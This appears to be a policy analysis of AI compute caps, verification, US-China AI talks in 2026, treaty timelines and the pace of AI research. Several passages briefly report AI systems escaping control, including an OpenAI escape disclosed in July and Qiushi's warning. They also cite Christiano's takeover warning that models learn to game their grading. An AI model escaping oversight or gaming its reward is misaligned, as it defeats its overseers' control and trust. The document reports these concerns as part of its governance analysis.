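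Estimates of *a* still differ by a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Bengio and colleagues cite a range of roughly 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about 20 for developers trying to match existing capabilities. This may be the most relevant figure for a cheat who wants to copy an existing model.

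| Yearly gain, *a* | Value of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap after one year | After three years | Time until the cap is worth 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 18 months |
| 50 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 14 months |

A cap might slow this progress, though no one has measured *a* under a ban on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the largest gains came from a few changes that help big models much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI calculates from the same study that the rate was about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, which is much closer to MIRI's cap. But the study mostly leaves out better data and later stages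 of training, and it extrapolates far beyond the scale of its experiments.

If *a* really is 10, meaning that the computing power needed to train a given model falls tenfold each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s four months to train today could be trained in the same time with only 100 of them in three years. Those chips would fit in a shipping container, whereas today's project needs a data centre that is hard to hide.

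Treaty drafts therefore provide for lowering the caps over time. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have governments reconsider the threshold every year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. But lower caps are harder to check. To hold capability steady with *a* = 10, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²¹ after three years, and 16 H100s could reach that in about 17 hours. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research, which would bring *a* closer to 1.

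### Checking what researchers are doing

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher considers that amount "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which ones were useful.

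Scher lists 28 ways to check or support research restrictions, many of which depend on people. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they already can at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or work full time inside AI companies. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Lie detectors are a weaker option because scientists have not shown that they screen people reliably.

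These methods work best against large projects. If each person in a secret programme had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one report would be 92% with 500 people and under 10% with 20. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so governments should expect to learn less from whistleblowers than past weapons programmes suggest. Monitoring what AI systems are working on could make up for some of this loss, but only on chips that inspectors already know about.

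### Secrets, dual-use chips and shrinking hardware

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a sceptical case by comparing AI with nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a scientific finding, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley expects a worse version of this problem with AI. More access gives inspectors more confidence but also exposes more secrets, and better AI tools help them both to detect violations and to deduce things they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

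Software could limit what inspectors see by telling them only whether a rule has been broken. Scher suggests using AI to review a company's code in this way, but admits that inspectors would have to be sure the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A less ambitious agreement would also need less access. Daley discusses one in which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any cap. Each would get some warning of what the other was building, although a country with a large lead might see little reason to join.

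Another objection is that AI chips have so many legitimate uses that inspectors could not tell them from prohibited ones. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that inspectors can always cut the power to a monitored data centre if they are unsure. They can, but this would be very expensive if they were often unsure. Using chips that can run models but not train them would be a cheaper solution, but manufacturers would have to design them first.

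Shrinking hardware needs are the most serious problem, because they make every secret site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten still think governments can track new chips, because so few companies can make them. If that tracking worked, anyone breaking the agreement would have to rely on chips hidden before it began. This is a good reason to start tracking chips early, whatever governments later decide about a cap. Tracking would not stop AI development using gaming chips and other consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

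### What regulators and export-control officers need

Every instrument depends on some of the same information, but governments have very different powers to get it.

| Instrument | What someone has to check | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a compute cap | The location and use of chips in every member state, and secret sites anywhere | Members agree to inspections | Rivals guard their secrets |
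| National regulation | Whether companies' training, tests and incident reports obey the law | Courts, searches and penalties | Little power abroad |
| Export controls | Where chips go and who uses them | Sellers keep records and want to stay in business | Inspectors need permission to enter foreign sites |
| Standards | Whether a developer ran the right test on the right model | Needs fewer secrets | Companies can refuse access |
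| Threats of sabotage | Whether a rival is close to automating AI research | Needs no consent | Outsiders cannot see much of the work |

Compliance is easiest for national regulators to check. They mostly oversee companies, which have no army or intelligence service to help them cheat, and they can demand more access than any rival government would get. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Congress could require the same at large AI data centres without China's agreement.

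Like treaty inspectors, export-control officers have to find chips abroad, but no treaty gives them access. Under the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips, they also have to check who is using rented chips. Chips that report their location would help them detect smuggling, but they would still need customer records from cloud companies to learn who is renting the chips.

Scher and Thiergart note that many of the methods would work for domestic rules as well as international ones. A government that wants to keep the option of a treaty open can therefore start by registering chips and testing inspections at home, where it already has the authority.

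## Whether the United States and China would agree

Reliable inspections would also make governments more willing to sign an agreement limiting AI development. The United States and China would each give something up by holding back their AI developers, and neither will do so if it expects the other to cheat and get ahead.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the two governments have agreed to hold back. A country gets *R* if both keep the agreement, *T* if it races while its rival holds back, and *P* if both race. A country that cheats gets *T* unless its rival finds out, which happens with probability *d*. The rival then starts racing too, and the cheat is left with *P*. Cheating is therefore worth (1 − *d*)*T* + *dP* on average, and restraint pays when

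*d* > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 10, *R* is 6 and *P* is 2, the chance of detection, *d*, must be above 50% for restraint to be worth more than cheating. Cheating is worth 7.6 on average if *d* is 30%, and 4.4 if it is 70%. The rival also has to find out early enough to respond, so a method that uncovers a secret project only after it has succeeded does not increase *d*.

If a government concludes that racing alone could end in loss of control, the value it places on cheating while its rival holds back (*T*) might fall to 5. Cheating would then be worth less to it than mutual restraint, even if nobody would ever find out.

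The government might still race because it expects its rival to. Suppose a country that holds back while its rival races gets *S* = 0. If the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 6*q* and racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance problem because each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

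The same fear would probably also lower *P*, since two reckless projects are no safer than one. With *P* at 1, a government needs only 50% confidence that its rival will hold back to do the same. If *P* falls below *S*, the government should hold back whatever its rival does, which is Browne's argument for a national ban.

Talks are more useful in an assurance problem, where both sides want to hold back and an incident hotline or an exchange of test results can raise *q*. If a side would gain by cheating, talks achieve little unless they lead to better detection. The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs. If only China feared loss of control, it would need a better than even chance of catching American cheating, while the United States could trust China with much less inspection.

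Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which is a reason to doubt that the United States and China face a simple prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates (*T*) is lower than many people in Washington assume, because a rival that falls behind has time to respond. But a gradual contest may also frighten governments less, giving them less reason for restraint.

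*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race without any agreement. Each team decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the level of safety it kept. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

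When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader keeps a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead on the same scale and *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it were more careful, its rival would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts that chance to 20%. The model therefore supports making the rivals less hostile as much as it supports Amodei's case for a lead.

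The AI race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's abilities. This suggests the United States and China should be careful about comparing their best models before they have agreed to any restraint. Sharing test methods or accident reports carries less of this risk.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI from these meetings, so the evidence for what they agreed is official statements and interviews.

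| Reported outcome | American evidence | Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry, May; Xinhua, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry and Xinhua, September |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's television interview, November | Absent from Xinhua's account of the meeting |
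| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television interview, November | Absent from Xinhua's account of the meeting |

The United States and China had cooperated a little on AI. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

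The White House's account of the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and Iran, but not AI. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. In remarks to reporters collected by Fudan's researchers, Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and Bessent described a planned protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Such a protocol would be fairly easy for both governments to accept because it would not require either to slow its AI development.

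The first official AI talks of Trump's second term took place in New York shortly before the September summit, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

After the summit, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says another exchange will take place by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same in substance but uses the term "AI".

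In the dialogue's name, "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about whether to build AI far more capable than humans. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use it, but China has mostly kept using "artificial intelligence".

The closest thing to a formal text in September was a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' militaries, which was not specifically about AI. China's foreign ministry said the countries would sign it later, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

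The incident channel could be useful, but neither government has explained how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have to warn China about an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July. Early warning signs could go unreported under a narrow rule, but a broad one might force companies to reveal security weaknesses to a rival government.

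### What happened in Shenzhen

Expectations for the November meeting were modest. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The claim about "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump, who told NBC after the meeting on 19 November that both leaders thought it would be good to have them. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His account is evidence that the leaders talked about safety, but not that either accepted a particular rule.

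The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI comes from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports what he told CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke of "major" military actions and operations. A rule for all military decisions would cover a drone choosing its target, but a rule for major operations might not. The claim is plausible, since Xi had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, but nobody could check compliance with a rule this vague.

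China's official account of the meeting confirms neither claim. Xinhua's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), quotes Xi as calling for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention minimum guardrails or military decisions. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but it covers the whole relationship between the two countries. In this account, too, Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" and only Trump about "super intelligence".

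It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, and he and He Lifeng were both in Shenzhen, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the next round. But there is no public confirmation of a separate session, and neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters story on Bessent's interview mentions one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

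### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration wants to cooperate on a few shared dangers while staying ahead. In September, Trump said, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might weaken American leadership. He later became more open to minimal ones, but on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he again said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

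The administration also rejects global rules, as Trump told the UN General Assembly in September. Bessent described another way common rules might develop when he said in May that the United States would build its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". He also argued that being ahead allowed the United States to discuss AI safety with China. After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

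China's government wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September and said it was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In November, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the ministry objected to closed groups and to dividing countries by ideology, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

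Xi has combined calls for AI safety with a complaint about American restrictions. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries should prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to Li and Yan (2026), in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*. He also said that they should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. An American official could reasonably take this second remark as a request to relax export controls.

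In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more striking statement. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in a party journal is not government policy, and China has not slowed its AI companies because of it. But if Xi and other senior leaders share this fear, *T* and *P* are both lower for China than simple rivalry would suggest.

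Both governments say they want to prevent criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep AI under human control. They also seem willing to compare tests. But their published accounts of the summits contain no compute cap, inspections or limit on how capable AI may become. An agreement on alerts and testing is therefore much more likely in the near future than one that stops either country from building a more powerful model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that it is very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together because both value AI for competition.

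American law is another obstacle. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which neither party can provide alone. Trump can set up an incident channel without the Senate, but his successor could drop it just as easily. The present arrangements also depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

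### What China wants from the talks

Specialists disagree about why Beijing is talking. McGuire suspects that it mainly wants American technology. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) makes a similar argument about the May summit as a whole, that Xi wants to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and buy time.

Some Chinese writing supports the sceptics. The Fudan analysis treats chip exports as the most practical and easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about the AI dialogue, a link McGuire wants American negotiators to refuse.

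In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) agrees that the United States should not trade chips for safety promises, but thinks China has become more serious about extreme risks since the 2024 talks. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Singer wants the two governments to start with a narrow discussion of how to test for the worst dangers, without revealing specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data from a model.

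In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains why China's attitude may have changed. Chinese officials first suspected that claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses, were American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expects Beijing to speed up work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

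The fear Lee describes is different from the one in *Qiushi*. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has less to gain from racing, while one that fears American cyberattacks has more to lose from holding back while the United States races, so its *S* is lower. In the assurance example, lowering *S* from 0 to −4 raises the confidence China would need in American restraint from 67% to 86%. Fear might therefore make China keener to reach an agreement but harder to reassure.

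Each country also suspects the other's motives. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). If both sides see safety talks as a trick by a worried competitor, the talks will do little to build confidence.

The events of November are some evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that Beijing is interested only in chips. The United States tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety, when Beijing might have suspended the dialogue instead. But Xi was hosting a regional summit and wanted to preserve the trade truce, so he had other reasons to be friendly.

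A better test would be whom China sends to the next round of talks and what they offer. China sent diplomats instead of technical experts in 2024, but economic officials led both countries' delegations in 2026, so the choice of delegates reveals little about China in particular. If China sent scientists who shared useful test results while the chip controls stayed in place, that would greatly strengthen the case for Singer's view. If it made every exchange conditional on access to chips, McGuire would appear to be right.

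### What other countries could do

Other countries cannot force the two great powers to agree, but they could make cheating less attractive. Suppose they impose a penalty *k* on any country caught breaking the limit. Restraint then pays when

*d* > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P* + *k*).

With the original numbers, a penalty of 8 lowers the necessary chance of detection from 50% to 25%. The Netherlands and Taiwan could impose a severe penalty because ASML and TSMC are so important to chipmaking. Their threat would be much more credible against China than against the United States, because the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on American technology and Taiwan also relies on American protection. China would have little reason to accept an agreement whose penalties applied only to itself.

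Other countries could also improve detection. A country outside the rivalry could host the trusted data centre that inspectors need to rerun samples of training. It could also help receive incident reports and remove commercial secrets from them before passing them on. The host would not need a frontier AI company for either job, but it would need excellent security because the site would be an obvious target for spies.

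Countries that might attract restricted work could promise early not to host it. This would reduce how much of that work moves abroad and make a deal between the United States and China more valuable to both. The promise would matter most from countries with cheap power and large data centres, which would also give up the most by making it.

Some countries may feel pressure to choose a side. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, and the United States made its declaration with nine other countries in November. Governments could join both groups' practical work on testing while refusing terms that exclude either group.

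Some protective measures do not require a deal between the United States and China. Singer notes that security at biological laboratories has to improve worldwide, and each government can start with those on its own territory.

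## How long each instrument takes and how much time it buys

Even if the United States and China wanted an agreement, they would need time to negotiate it, and companies would keep improving their models in the meantime. The table shows how long seven instruments took to get from formal proposal to first enforceable duty.

| Instrument | Formal proposal | First enforceable duty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
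| US rule on rented chips | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | August 1923 | 1 year 9 months |
| European standard on quality management for AI | May 2023 | None by October 2025, when a draft went out for comment | Over 2 years 5 months |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | July 1989 | 4 years 3 months |
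| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 for banned uses; August 2026 for general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months; 5 years 3 months |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty | May 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 7 months |

The four days somewhat understate how long the export rule took, because officials wrote it in private before they announced it. But BIS could move quickly because it already had the legal power to control exports and did not need a vote or a public consultation. A later government can reverse such a rule just as easily. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 two days before exporters would have had to comply with it that May.

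SB 53 needed the approval of only one legislature and one governor, and it mostly required frameworks and reports that leading companies already produced. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had also spent 2024 on a stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. California took almost two years to enact SB 53, counting from that first attempt.

The five governments that negotiated the Washington treaty all wanted to avoid the cost of a battleship race. The American secretary of state named the ships to scrap in his opening speech, and the negotiators did not have to design an inspection system. They signed within three months, though ratification took another 18 months. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had none of these advantages. The Soviet delegation walked out for over a year, the two sides had to agree on detailed inspections, and the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took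 effect.

A binding limit on frontier AI, like the Washington treaty, would need few parties, but it would demand far more of them and would require inspections. Fear can shorten negotiations. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in under two weeks, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it took effect that October. But their governments had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, so much of the work was already done.

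### How fast AI is moving

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks at the company. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

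The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about two years of its earlier progress in one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 in other analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

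Readers have to take part of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of an August report, it said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

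In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and credited one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that by September AI completed 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

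Google's two statements could both be true. AI can do much of the work without raising the overall pace if progress would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after several newer models had come out, though he had a commercial reason to make them sound impressive. METR's estimate deserves more weight than either statement because outsiders saw the internal data, but it covers only one company.

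Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, but if it is right, the dangerous period is shorter than the time the EU took to regulate general-purpose models.

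### Why forecasters disagree

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) gives a clear argument for expecting superintelligence very soon. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in METR's assessment. The argument treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Each year, compute adds *h* to the logarithm of capability and efficiency adds *g*. If total growth doubles while *h* stays the same, efficiency has to add 2*g* + *h* a year, which is 2 + *h*/*g* times its old rate, or 2.5 to 3 times if *h* is between half of *g* and all of it.

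Cotra uses a slightly wider range, a speedup of two to three times, because the estimates are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be making researchers four to nine times as productive to produce that speedup. Cotra thinks the real figure is nearer ten, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about twelve times as productive. If each new model speeds up the researchers further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

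Sceptics reply that some work won't speed up. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Huxiu applies to AI research, making a share *f* of the work *s* times faster speeds up the whole by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole process is 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it at most five times faster. Data centres take a long time to build, and nobody can automatically check whether an open-ended research idea is good. People therefore disagree mostly about whether the share of work that AI can't speed up will keep shrinking. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

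Forecasters also see different data. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, whereas Anthropic's unreleased models clearly show the acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

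More data may not soon settle whether AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting at least seven kinds of curve, from a straight line to an exponential, and curves that look similar over a few years can diverge greatly afterwards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

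### One year, three years or ten

| Time left | What could take effect in time | What would probably come too late |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Export rules, executive orders, a state law like SB 53, an incident channel, enforcement of existing laws | A treaty with new inspections, a law as complex as the AI Act, a new European standard |
| Three years | Also a narrow federal law and a treaty among a few states, if they start soon | A law that takes as long as the AI Act |
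| Ten years | Nearly everything | A treaty that takes as long as the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty |

With one year left, governments would mostly have to use powers they already have. A treaty would be possible only if leaders were frightened enough to act as they did in 1963 and accepted the inspection methods available today. Three years would be long enough for a treaty as quick as the Washington one, though secure chips would barely be ready. In ten years, governments could build almost any of these institutions, but export controls would be less useful by then if China catches up in chipmaking, as Amodei expects.

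Faster progress also makes slow instruments more likely to be out of date when they take effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If AI now develops twice as fast, it will advance as much during a three-year negotiation as it used to in six years. Since a government can't know how much time is left, it risks far more by delaying work on a treaty than by delaying an export rule it could issue in days.

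### How far ahead the United States is

Chip controls are meant to gain some of this time by slowing China down. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. For 2026, it reports an average gap of four months between the best models with published weights, which are mostly Chinese, and the best closed ones. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that China's top models were several months or more behind. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

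Other estimates measure the gap between US and Chinese AI in test scores, and by that measure it looks small. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October.

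Models with similar scores can be many months apart. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading American model. But OpenAI's o3 had passed that score seven and a half months earlier. The percentage also depends on the scale of the index, so months are the more useful measure.

The lag measured in months can change sharply from one week to the next because companies release models irregularly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, also distinguishes how long ago the leader had what the follower has now from how long the follower will need to match today's leader. A government considering a pause needs to know how long catching up will take, which is much harder to estimate. It could take longer than seven months, since Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn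 from during a pause, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

### How much of the lead comes from chip controls

China has much less computing power than the United States. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

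A rough calculation converts this gap into a time lag. If effective compute (the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows by a factor *G* each year, a rival with 1/*D* as much is ln *D*/ln *G* years behind. Here *D* is about 14. If each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become 3 to 10 times more efficient, *G* is between 12 and 40, and the lag is nine to thirteen months. This assumes that each country uses its largest site to train one model. Most estimates of the actual lag are shorter, so Chinese companies probably make up some of the deficit through distillation, more efficient training methods, and rented or smuggled chips.

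Smuggling has been large compared with China's own production. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts expected more, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary. Legal imports could matter more than smuggling or domestic production. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November were about three times the maximum BIS expected Huawei to make in 2025, and each H200 is more powerful than Huawei's chips of that year.

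American controls are only one cause of the shortage, since Beijing held up those H200s. Lee writes in DigiChina that Chinese officials had slowed earlier purchases because they worried about depending on American technology, even though leading AI companies wanted the chips for work that domestic chips couldn't do.

Lower investment is another cause of China's lag. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. The effects of investment and chip access are hard to separate, because investors may put less into Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. Some of the lag may also reflect the government's priorities. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services more than to build AI that matches humans at everything.

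These data can't show how large the lag would have been without controls, because Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023 and the United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022. Chinese companies also kept buying H800s for another year after that. Chinese engineers may even have learned to train models more cheaply because chips were scarce, which would offset part of the delay.

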